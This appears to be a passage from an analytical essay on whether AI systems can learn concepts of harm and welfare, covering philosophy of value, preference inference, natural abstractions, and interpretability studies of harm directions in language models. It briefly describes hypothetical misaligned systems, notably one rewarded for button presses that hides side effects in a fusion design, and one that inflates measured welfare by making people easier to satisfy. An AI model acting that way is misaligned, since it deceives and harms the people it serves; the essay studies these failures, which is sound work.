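Tsu replies that people could apply a concept without a feature common to all its cases. He cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. People also reason by default. If they are told that Tweety is a bird, they infer that Tweety flies, but they withdraw the inference if they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Or their skill may come from a shared way of life. Tsu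 describes an elderly man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice what they had in common and still not know why the word "piety" applied.

These replies count against the claim that all wrong acts share a feature, but a learner doesn't need one shared feature. Resemblance to a typical case and a default with exceptions are also patterns in the features that it could learn. Tsu also doubts that people could pick up a common feature too complex for anyone to state. This doubt has less force for machines, since a neural network can learn to recognise a handwritten 7 even though nobody can write down what all sevens have in common. The case of the dancing son would be harder for a learner, because it would need to know what the parents and their neighbours think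 of the dance, and that information isn't in the dance itself.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that people couldn't apply a word so consistently to things that weren't otherwise similar. If two cases differ in moral status, some other difference should explain it, which is why people who defend abortion but not infanticide have to say how the two differ. Tsu answers that people consistently apply "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. Whether the minerals count as similar depends on how we measure similarity, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith don't supply a measure.

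This matters in practice because every learner has some measure of similarity, whether or not its designers chose it. Two learners with different measures can agree on all the examples and disagree about the next case. A learner that compares crystal structures will separate jadeite from nephrite, while one that compares what people carve and sell will group them together as jade. A useful measure for harm would presumably have to include how people react to things as well as what happens to their bodies.

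A learner may also face situations where there is no human judgment to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes an argument that a wise person can judge new situations reliably only if a finite number of considerations matter and they affect one another in regular ways. Some critics reply that this expects too much of wise people, whose skill may fail in utterly new circumstances. If the critics are right, some situations have no settled human answer.

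Väyrynen questions whether shapelessness has anything special to do with values. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms either, and it seems impossible to say which experiences are painful without already understanding "painful". Biologists also name bodily structures that can develop normally with one of the genes involved disabled, so the names don't correspond neatly to anything at the level of genes. He concludes that such cases show, at most, that we can't reduce a property to something else. He also finds no direct argument in the literature that value terms are shapeless in the strong sense.

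If he is right, the lack of a definition is no reason in itself to expect a learner to fail with harm, since image classifiers recognise horses without one. But the two concepts differ in their borderline cases. When a classifier is unsure about an odd-looking pony, a vet can settle the matter, and little depends on the answer. People may still disagree about a doubtful harm after every test has been done, and a system that uses the concept as a goal may meet doubtful cases far more often than its teachers did. Experiments are needed to find out how well language models cope with harm in practice.

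### What a fully informed self would want

Defining welfare by natural facts would provide a way out of the circle that didn't depend entirely on examples. Railton offers such a definition, a refined version of the desire theory of welfare that corrects for people's tendency to want things out of ignorance or confusion. For any person A, Railton imagines A+, who is the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and no defect in reasoning about how to achieve his aims. A thing is good for A if A+ would want A to seek it, supposing that A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation. What A+ wants for himself doesn't count, because his needs differ from A's. He has no use for more information, for example, while A may badly need some.

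Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear liquids would soon help, even with his homesickness. He can also see how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Taking all this into account, he would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids. The definition isn't verbally circular, because it doesn't mention health, injury or flourishing. It also implies that the things that are good for a person have something in common, a relation to what that person would want, though a physicist or chemist couldn't see it.

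Railton adds that the liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts behind Lonnie-Plus's approval, such as the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes and the likely results of each drink, and not because of the approval itself. He compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed person might give a certain rate of decay a probability of one in five, but the physical facts, not the person's judgement, make it one in five. This deals with part of the "ask me" regress, because nobody has to ask Lonnie-Plus anything and a forged "Yes" wouldn't change what is good for Lonnie.

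### Does the idealisation bring values back?

The definition contains no value words, but someone still has to decide what makes A+ a better judge than A. Railton introduces A+ because actual desires don't have enough authority to settle what is desirable, which is already a judgement about which desires to respect. Once someone has made that judgement, a learner can apply the definition without circularity, just as they can apply "fatal poison" once someone has chosen death as the effect that defines it.

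Applying the definition requires other judgements too. Learning everything about oneself might change one's personality, and Railton admits that it could disturb the very desires it is meant to reveal, much as asking people about their preferences can change them. He says that a "perturbation theory" is needed to deal with this. Such a theory would have to distinguish insight from disturbance. Suppose that vivid knowledge of every disease he could catch makes Lonnie-Plus so anxious that he wants Lonnie never to travel again. Perhaps he has finally grasped the risks, or perhaps the knowledge has made him ill. To decide, we need a concept of mental health, which is one of the concepts we were trying to explain.

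The order in which A+ learns things might also affect what A+ ends up wanting. Railton suggests that we could work out the desires of A+ through a series of small changes in belief, since we often know how one new fact would change what someone wants. He concedes that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he calls a "big if". A patient who vividly imagined chemotherapy before imagining the years of life it might give her could end up with different wishes than if she had imagined them in the reverse order. The definition would then give two answers for her, and someone would have to choose between them.

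A more practical problem is that, for Railton, what is good for a person at a given time depends on the facts about them at that time, and he leaves aside the complications that arise when interests change. Before taking the drug that leaves people contented but unable to follow a conversation, a person might have a fully informed self who would be horrified at the prospect. Afterwards, with different abilities and tastes, the same person might have a fully informed self who wanted the doses to continue. A system that went by the later facts could raise everyone's measured welfare by making people easier to satisfy. To prevent this, its designers would have to decide which version of the person to use when judging welfare.

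Railton does avoid one obvious way of bringing in values, which is to require A+ to be kind. He accepts that some people may be made in such a way that they would benefit from things the rest of us find wrong or repulsive. He would rather call such things morally bad, or in bad taste, than deny that they are good for those people. Requiring kindness would make the results more comfortable, but it would put a value term back into the definition, and philosophers dispute the shape of "kind".

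These judgements hardly affect Lonnie's case, because almost any reasonable way of informing him would turn him against the milk. They matter much more for the contentment drug. The idealisation therefore reintroduces value judgements more in some cases than in others, and least where people already agree. This is still an improvement on an undefined notion of welfare, because a learner can investigate dehydration and its effects on Lonnie without taking a view on the drug.

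The learner would still need evidence of what A+ wants, and A+ doesn't exist. Railton thinks ordinary experience provides some. Lonnie feels much worse after drinking the milk. He then notices a familiar 7-Up sign, drinks several bottles over the day and feels much better the next morning. After more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. If people's wants generally move towards their interests in this way, people should usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and they should agree most about basic needs. Railton predicts both but doesn't claim to have confirmed either.

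Railton also expects the process to be less reliable when the link between a choice and its results is indirect. Lonnie felt the effects of the milk soon after drinking it, but someone whose habit damages their health over thirty years has far less chance to learn from it. According to Railton, people quite often live a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests, and a culture can teach them to want things that are bad for them. A system that inferred welfare from people's choices would count those mistaken choices as evidence of what is good for them.

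## Can the target be learned from human choices, labels and language?

To learn what is good for Lonnie from his choices, a system would have to recognise that drinking the milk was a mistake. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that even a complete record of someone's behaviour can't separate what they want from the mistakes they make.

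### Wants and mistakes

Computer scientists call the task of inferring what people want from what they do *inverse reinforcement learning*. Most methods assume that people choose what they want most, apart from random slips. Random slips average out over many choices, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, which can look like preferences. For example, someone who always underestimates how long a journey takes would seem to want to be late.

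Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person by two unknowns. The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number, higher for what the person wants more. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

Suppose Lonnie drinks milk whenever he is ill. Both of these explanations fit:

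- Lonnie wants to recover (milk 0, clear liquids 1), and he picks the option with the lower number.
- Lonnie wants milk (milk 1, clear liquids 0), and he picks the option with the higher number.

Watching Lonnie through a hundred more illnesses wouldn't rule out either. Every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. With that planner, Lonnie would drink the milk whether he wanted milk, a quick recovery or a universe full of paperclips.

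Scientists often have data that fit many hypotheses, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule of thumb called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- Lonnie wants nothing. Every action has a reward of 0, and his planner produces his behaviour anyway.
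- Lonnie never makes a mistake. Whatever he does has a reward of 1, everything else has 0, and his planner picks the highest.
- Lonnie is always wrong. Whatever he does has a reward of −1, everything else has 0, and his planner picks the lowest.

Each absurd pair is only a few lines of code longer than the shortest description of Lonnie's behaviour. No pair that fits his behaviour can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. If the description takes a million characters, the absurd pairs might take a million and one hundred. A realistic pair also has to specify how far he goes wrong in each situation, which might take another fifty thousand.

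These figures are invented, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the extra length without proving it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include such differences. Behaviour alone doesn't determine them, because people disagree about which choices are irrational, and one person may give different answers at different times. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic pair could be written as a single character.

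A shorter argument shows that simplicity can't distinguish a person's wants from the exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then does what p would do. If it receives −R, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair fits the behaviour perfectly and is about as simple as the original. A record of choices is consistent with this reversal, just as the definitions of harm and benefit were, so it can break the circle of definitions only when combined with an assumption about how people choose.

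Caution alone wouldn't protect a system that lacked such an assumption. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to Lonnie and the wrong one −1, and the system doesn't know which is which. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, which is 1 less than the best result and half the shortfall from choosing the wrong drink.

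People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. Some would be easy to state. The assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed pair, but not the pair in which Lonnie never makes a mistake. To rule that out, we might add that someone who soon regrets a choice probably chose badly. This gives the right answer about the milk but the wrong one about a person who regrets a vaccination because of a sore arm. Someone has to decide which regrets to count, and that decision is partly about what is good for people.

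Even if a person never made a mistake, their choices wouldn't show everything they care about. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect. Their choices can't show how much they care, but a system that could affect those strangers would need to know.

### The frozen brain

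Labels seem to avoid this difficulty, because if a person labels the milk "bad for Lonnie", the system doesn't have to guess at anyone's planner. But labels cover only the cases someone thought to include, and the system has to extend them to the rest.

One example of the problem in writing on value-laden categories is "person", a category a system would need in order to identify whom it must not harm. Suppose programmers label thousands of examples as "person" or "not a person", including Alice, who is alive and well, and a rock. None of them thinks of a brain that a company froze after its owner's legal death, in the hope that doctors will one day revive her.

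The frozen brain is much more like the rock than like Alice in temperature, movement and electrical activity. A learner that looks for the simplest rule consistent with the labels will probably classify the brain as a non-person, perhaps with great confidence, whereas the programmers would hesitate. If revival is possible, destroying the brain might kill someone, so a system meant to avoid harming people should treat it as a person until somebody shows otherwise.

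"Alive now" and "alive now, or possibly alive again" gave the same label for every example, so ten million more examples of the same kinds wouldn't help the learner choose between them. The programmers could add the frozen brain to the list, but they might then encounter a detailed brain scan stored on a disk, which raises different considerations.

A more promising remedy is for the system to ask people about cases that are unlike its examples. This should catch many errors, but it depends on how the system measures unlikeness. A system that compares physical properties might treat a frozen brain like any other frozen tissue in a laboratory, even though people would consider it unusual because of what might happen to the person whose brain it is. To recognize when to ask, the system therefore needs some of the same information about what people care about. The people it asks may also disagree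 with each other.

### Labels and what the labeller can see

A sincere label can also mislead because the labeller sees only part of the case. Wentworth imagines a system that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves. He ranks those worlds low, so the system may learn that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

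The same thing could happen with ordinary labels for harm. Suppose a rater reads a chatbot's advice about a rash and marks it harmless. The rater knows how the advice reads but not what happened to the patient. A system trained on many such ratings will learn to recognise advice that reads well. That may be good enough if bad advice usually sounds bad, but the system won't detect advice that sounds sensible and makes people ill.

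The obvious correction is to train the system so that its goals concern the genocide itself, or the patient, rather than the pictures or the text. This requires the system to have a concept corresponding to the labeller's concept of a patient getting worse.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a reason to hope that a system would acquire such concepts without anyone defining them. An *abstraction* is a summary that leaves out most details of a thing and keeps those that help predict other things, such as the macro-variable "enough theobromine to make this dog ill". In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he sets out the hypothesis in three parts: many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones that people use, and they mostly consist of the information about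 a thing that still matters far away from it.

Wentworth's example is a water bottle. It contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe its lid. The exact motion of each particle makes no difference to anyone across the room, because noise destroys that information on the way. Wentworth has proved that, in worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours, only information that is passed along almost perfectly matters at a great distance. He acknowledges that the theorem doesn't establish that minds will share concepts, which is still a hypothesis.

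He finds some evidence for it in how quickly babies learn words. A learner with no expectations about which categories are likely would need a separate label for every possible image, because every way of labelling the remaining images would be as plausible as any other. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples, so it must start with a much shorter list of candidate categories. If babies and machines have similar lists, a few examples might be enough for a machine too.

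If the hypothesis is true, people would also have to tell a learner less about poison. Causal feature learning does not itself favour grouping effects by survival. But a death affects a person's family, employer and bank, whereas a slight change in a hormone usually affects none of them. Any learner that predicted human affairs would need a variable for whether someone was alive, so it might group effects by survival without being told to.

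More than one abstraction may fit the same thing, though. Asked about whales in an interview, Wentworth replies that "fish", which people once considered whales to be, and "mammal" are both natural categories, and that a whale shares something with the members of each. "Fish" is more useful for predicting the shape of its body, and "mammal" for predicting its genes and metabolism. Natural abstractions would give a learner a short list of sensible groupings, but someone would still have to choose among them.

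Wentworth distinguishes the things people value from human values themselves. People care about trees, windows and other people, and rarely about individual molecules. In an online discussion, he put the probability at 85% or more that his natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was much less sure that human values are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

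Contentment, conversation and friendship may all be natural abstractions, and a learner could predict exactly how the contentment drug would affect each of them. It still couldn't tell whether the drug was harmful, because that depends on how much each of them matters. If Wentworth is right, a learner could work out most of the kinds of effect by itself, but not how much weight to give each one.

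### The pointers problem

Even finding the columns can be difficult, because people's values refer to things as people understand them. For example, we can't observe another person's happiness directly, so we infer it from their smiles and words, and a smile may be forced. Statisticians call a quantity that we infer but never observe a *latent variable*, and Wentworth argues that most of the things people value are latent variables in their own models of the world.

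People want their friends to be happy, not merely to look happy, so a system should go by the facts rather than anyone's impressions. But the facts may include nothing that matches a variable in the person's model. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Merely believing that the ghosts were happy would not satisfy this person, and there are no ghosts to make happy. The *pointers problem* is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and to say what "correspond" means.

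Many past concepts of harm would have raised this problem. Suppose a mother in 1850 believed that foul air caused cholera and wanted her children kept safe from that air. A system that used her model would remove the smells and leave the contaminated water. If it used a modern model instead, it would find no disease-causing vapour to protect the children from and would have to decide what she really wanted.

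It is easy to work out what a mother would have asked for if she had learned how cholera spreads. She wanted her children to live, so she would have asked for clean water. People have often discovered that something they cared about was different from what they thought, and a system could learn from how they responded. This works less well when people disagree about what should replace the old idea. Someone who stops believing that disturbing a grave hurts the dead may decide that it harms nobody, or that it still wrongs the family.

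Wentworth does not think such failures are typical. He thinks the word "tree" refers to a real pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. The same is probably true of kidney failure, pain and sleep. A system that understands English well has presumably already learned which patterns many such words refer to, since people use the words to describe the world. Researchers can now look inside language models to see what the models have learned about the word "harm".

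### Harmfulness inside language models

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a few dozen layers of calculation. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its *activation*. To find out how a model represents harm, researchers can subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a *direction*, and the further a request's activation lies along it, the more the request resembles the harmful ones. Researchers can also add the direction to a harmless request's activation and see how the model's answer changes. This intervention can show whether the direction affects the answer or is only correlated with it.

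Companies train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a direction found in this way might represent only the refusal. To separate harmfulness from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The study used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. The activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, but mainly by whether the model refused at the end of the whole input, after some formatting markers.

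Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at "No", although the same direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. The models therefore represent something about harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness directions differ from one category of risk to another, while the refusal directions are more alike. This makes sense because fraud and assault have little in common, but a model can decline to help with either in the same words.

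In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) studied how much categories of harm have in common. They used CatQA, a collection of harmful questions that Rishabh Bhardwaj and two colleagues published in 2024. It has 11 categories with five subcategories each. For each of the 55 subcategories, they trained a *linear probe* to distinguish ten of its questions from ten harmless requests. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, and its weights define a direction. If the subcategories had nothing in common, the 55 directions would be unrelated. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a single direction accounted for 95% of the set in every layer but one, by a standard measure of how well one direction can summarise many.

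That is a striking amount of common structure, but some of it may come from the study's design. All 55 probes seem to have used the same ten harmless requests for comparison, so they may share whatever set those requests apart. The probes were also less accurate on material from other sources. They were right about 90% of the time on unseen data from the same sources, but only 65% of the time on average when distinguishing harmful requests from school mathematics problems, where guessing would give 50%. The middle layers did better than the others. When Shah and colleagues looked at individual words, "weapons" and "attack" scored highly, but so did "say", "top" and "stopped".

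Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were also accurate, so the common direction doesn't contain all the information that probes can use.

### What remains in each category

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, examined the remainder by writing pairs of requests that differ mainly in intent, a better comparison than harmful questions with unrelated requests. In one pair, the harmful request is about using a stolen ID to claim someone else's tax refund, and the harmless one is about filing one's own refund correctly. They used 100 pairs for each of the 11 CatQA categories and another 100 drawn from all of them. They tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

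From the mixed pairs they calculated a general harm direction, g, which they scaled to a length of 1. From each category's pairs they calculated a direction v for that category. They then subtracted the part of v that lies along g:

remainder = v − (v · g) g

If the general direction g points east, and v goes three steps east and four steps north, the remainder is the four steps north, which include no movement along g.

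Park and colleagues added these remainders to 100 harmless requests and asked the three models whether the requests could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for the single category of hate, harassment and violence had the two largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The remainders for the other five categories, including fraud and malware, changed the answers little or not at all and seemed mostly to represent the topic.

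The three models ranked the categories in almost the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. When the remainders were ranked by how often they led to refusals, the correlations were lower, at 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the proportion of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but led to refusals only 1% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by just 5.1 points but led to refusals 7.1% of the time.

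Physical harm may have a small remainder because the general direction already covers most of it, so a small remainder doesn't mean that a model treats a category as less harmful. The division is also imperfect. No remainder overlaps with the general direction at the layer where Park and colleagues added it, but adding one usually moved the activations towards the general direction in later layers.

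The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict the close agreement between models from three companies. This agreement is weak evidence for the hypothesis, though, because all three models learned from text that people wrote, much of it probably the same, and that could make them agree even if the hypothesis were false. The evidence is also limited because all the comparisons used the same categories and the models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

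Training models to refuse may be another source of common structure. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce harmful answers, rather than how they recognise harmful requests. They found that different types of harm share a mechanism, so disabling it for one type, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other types, such as hate speech. The mechanism was largely separate from the model's useful abilities, but mainly in models with safety training. In one family of models, this separation appeared gradually during the training.

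If refusal training creates some of this structure, a model may group various harms together partly because its developers treated them alike. Orgad and colleagues found that disabling the mechanism had the side effect of making the models refuse harmless questions about money more often, which supports this explanation. They suggest that the mechanism is closely tied to the topics a model has learned to refuse.

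### Which effect were the models given?

Causal feature learning needs data on the chosen effect. For a language model, most of that data is text. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token, so the "effect" of a passage is what people tend to write after it. Later training adds a second effect, whether people approve of an answer or it satisfies a set of rules. Neither stage records whether anyone became ill, lost money or lived a worse life.

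The researchers' own choices also affected what counted as harmful. Shah and colleagues counted a request as harmful if it came from CatQA. Park and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. This gave clean comparisons but excluded any harmful request that the model answered. Their harm directions therefore reflect harms that the model had already learned to refuse.

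Many of CatQA's subcategories, such as physical abuse, ransomware and identity theft, plainly hurt people. Others are not plainly harmful, including election advertising, lobbying and activism under "political campaigning", and retirement planning, tax planning and debt management under "tailored financial advice". Good advice about debt leaves most people better off. A company might still want to keep a chatbot away from these subjects, for example to avoid lawsuits or accusations of political bias. The categories seem to reflect what a company would rather not be involved in, as well as what makes people's lives worse.

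How much this matters depends on the prompts. In one of Park and colleagues' pairs on financial advice, the harmful request is for a plan to put all of someone's savings into a single fashionable stock, and the harmless one is for an explanation of why it is wise to diversify. The two differ in whether they put the person's savings in real danger, whatever the reason for having the category. Shah and colleagues compared questions about tax planning with unrelated harmless requests, so their probe could have succeeded just by detecting that a question was about tax.

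A learner that did well on these labels would have found the causal partition for "people put this on a list of harms" or "the model's makers want it refused". These are real effects, like people's judgement that an image shows a 7. For a handwritten digit, that judgement may be all we want, because a 7 that nobody could read as a 7 would be useless. But people can all agree about whether something is harmful and still be wrong.

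### What people call harmful and what harms them

In the late 1950s, doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide as an unusually safe sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked it to severe malformations in babies. A language model trained only on text from before 1960 would probably have grouped thalidomide with the harmless sedatives, because that is how people described it. A learner that used birth records as its effect variable could have distinguished thalidomide from the other sedatives, if it had enough cases and a way to adjust for differences between women who took the drug and women who didn't.

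A modern language model would class thalidomide as dangerous in pregnancy, because people discovered the effect and wrote about it. Text is a second-hand record of a vast number of trials, accidents and post-mortems. For most poisons, people's judgments and the actual effects now agree closely enough that the difference hardly matters. A model might even combine facts from separate reports to identify a danger that nobody had described. But it would still depend on people having recorded the relevant effects, and they are least likely to have recorded harms that are slow, rare or suffered by people whom nobody asked.

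To find out whether a model tracks welfare or usage, researchers would have to test cases where the two differ. They could train a model on text up to a certain date, find its harm direction, and check whether it identified the drugs that later proved dangerous better than doctors did at the time. They could also test practices that people once condemned and later found to be harmless. None of the four studies of language models did this, so their results fit either kind of model about equally well.

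Even this test would work only where people eventually agreed about the facts and their importance. With the contentment drug, later evidence might show exactly what the patients gained and lost without showing whether the drug had harmed them. The model could accurately predict who would call the drug a benefit and who would call it a harm, but those predictions would not be enough for a system that had to decide whether to administer the drug.

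A system may also have the right concept and not act on it. The models that Orgad and colleagues altered could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, which shows that recognising harm and producing it depend on partly different mechanisms. The models that Zhao and colleagues studied sometimes answered requests that their activations represented as harmful.

Wentworth made a related point in response to the suggestion that a system with a good command of English would solve the pointers problem. Suppose engineers train a system to get a person to press a button as often as possible, and she promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. Even if the system can infer that she wants a safe generator, it could still give her a design with side effects she wouldn't notice until after pressing the button, because its training rewarded the press. A more accurate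 concept of harm would help the system predict what she would object to, and it could use those predictions either to remove the side effects or to make them harder to notice.

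## Can a neutral measure stand in for welfare?

If choices, labels and language don't reliably show what is good for people, designers could give a system a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare. Researchers have proposed measuring whether a person survives, how much a person's actions can influence the future, and how little a system disturbs the world. Each of these looks neutral because anyone could calculate it without an opinion on what makes a life go well.

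### Survival

A bird in a forest has a lot of information about its surroundings, but only some of it matters to the bird. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose that information is meaningful to a system if the system needs it to keep existing.

To apply the definition, a researcher chooses a system, its environment, a period of time and a *viability function*, V, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of the period. The researcher then compares what happens normally with what happens after scrambling, which replaces the match between the system and its environment with chance:

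value of the information = V(normal) − V(scrambled)

Some birds store food and remember where they put it. If we moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would be useless and it would be more likely to die within a year, so the information in those memories has a high value. Swapping rocks between fields would barely change how many crumble into dust, so whatever a rock's state reveals about its field has almost no value to the rock.

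Scrambling only part of the information shows which part matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated an agent in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contained food. The agent knew which one, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. But it could eat at once if the food was in any of the three middle places, so confusing those three did it no harm. It only needed to know whether the food was at the left end, at the right end or in between. That takes 1.37 bits, so the other 0.95 bits were meaningless to it.

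The same calculation can separate foods from poisons. An imaginary forager comes across carrots, parsnips, hemlock and belladonna equally often, and can tell all four apart, which takes 2 bits of information. She eats the first two and leaves the others alone, so she would survive just as well if she confused carrots with parsnips, or hemlock with belladonna. Only 1 bit is meaningful, and it divides the plants into foods and fatal poisons. However, the division depends on what she does with the information. If she never ate wild plants, none of the 2 bits would affect her survival, but hemlock would still be a poison. Using death as the effect variable, as in the imaginary trial of six substances, is a simpler way to classify substances.

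Someone still has to choose the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, which is high when a system stays within a narrow range of states. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a body's atoms make a living body, so a body with high entropy is almost certainly dead. But low entropy doesn't show that a body is alive, since a frozen corpse also stays within a narrow range of states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also mention using the probability that the system is in a viable state, but this requires a list of viable states. To write that list for human beings, someone would have to decide whether to include the state of a patient who still breathes after losing most of the brain.

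Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function from outside, much as an economist might choose a utility function. They defend this choice on the grounds that viability applies to any physical system and that almost any goal requires an agent to go on existing. This is a good reason to include survival in a measure of welfare, but not to exclude everything else, which they don't suggest.

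If a dentist's anaesthetic carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, a system that used survival as its proxy for welfare would class it as a very weak poison, because it would ignore the pain the anaesthetic prevents. A scald that hurts for a week and then heals wouldn't count as harm, and neither would torture that left no lasting damage.

Measuring contraception by its effect on survival gives different results depending on which system the researcher chooses. Contraception improves survival for a woman who would otherwise risk a dangerous pregnancy. For a woman with access to excellent maternity care, a pill with a small risk of blood clots might slightly reduce survival. If the system is a whole population, a contraceptive that everyone took would count as a deadly poison, because the population would die out within a lifetime. None of these results reflects the usual reason people use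 contraception, which is that they don't want a child now.

The choice of period matters too. Over one day, eating hemlock greatly affects survival, while missing a meal doesn't. Over a year, food matters as much as poison, and the full effect of cigarettes appears only over decades. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest periods from about a tenth of a second, the fastest reaction time, to a hundred years.

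Survival works well as a measure for concepts where people already accept death as the defining effect, such as fatal poison and starvation. It still requires a few value judgements in these cases, but they are easy to state. Using survival to measure harm assumes that nothing matters except staying alive, which is a large and implausible value judgement.

### The ability to act

A person who is alive but locked in a cell has lost something that survival doesn't measure. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much a person's actions could influence what happens next. If A is a sequence of actions and S the state of the world afterwards, the empowerment of someone in situation s is

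E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

Here *I* is *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing the actions would reveal about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person could bring about.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. A person wants to go through C, but the robot wrongly guesses B and opens only that door. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C, without having to work out what the person wants. If staying put counts as an outcome, opening B alone gives the person two outcomes, or 1 bit of empowerment, and opening B and C gives three, or 1.58 bits. Opening the other doors adds no outcomes, because A is too small for the person and D leads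 to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues tested this on a simulated person trapped by four blocks in the middle of a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks. An assistant that guessed the person's goal from a short list succeeded every time if the right goal was on the list, but only 55% of the time if it wasn't. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person waited beside it forever. An assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials, though the person took 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.57.

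They also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a program that could override their controls. Computing empowerment was too slow for this, so as a rough substitute the program measured how widely the craft's final positions varied when it tried random actions. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the program's reward included this measure and 17% of the time when it didn't. But the program's main reward was for landing, with empowerment as a small bonus. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the program concentrated on hovering, because a craft can move in more directions in the air than on the ground, and sometimes prevented landing altogether.

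Empowerment counts what a person could do, including things they would never try. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses *effective empowerment*, the influence a person's actions have when they behave as usual. This is easier to estimate because a system can learn it by watching the person. In a test with no human players, an assistant based on this measure helped a simulated cook score 91 points in a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked. The cook scored 39 with an assistant that tried to infer its rewards and 69 with one that moved at random.

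Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how much people get, on average, of what they want, provided that the system looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that no state of the world is more likely to appeal to people than any other. Real people want to be at home far more often than in a ditch, so the assumption replaces information about what people want with a rule that treats all outcomes alike.

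Effective empowerment has another weakness as a measure of harm, because it covers only the influence a person usually has. Taking the vote away from someone who never votes would leave their effective empowerment unchanged, although most people would say that they had lost something.

### People who want fewer options

Every measure of this kind works poorly for people who want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel wherever they like. An assistant might keep the couple's empowerment higher by stopping them from becoming parents, but it shouldn't try to do that.

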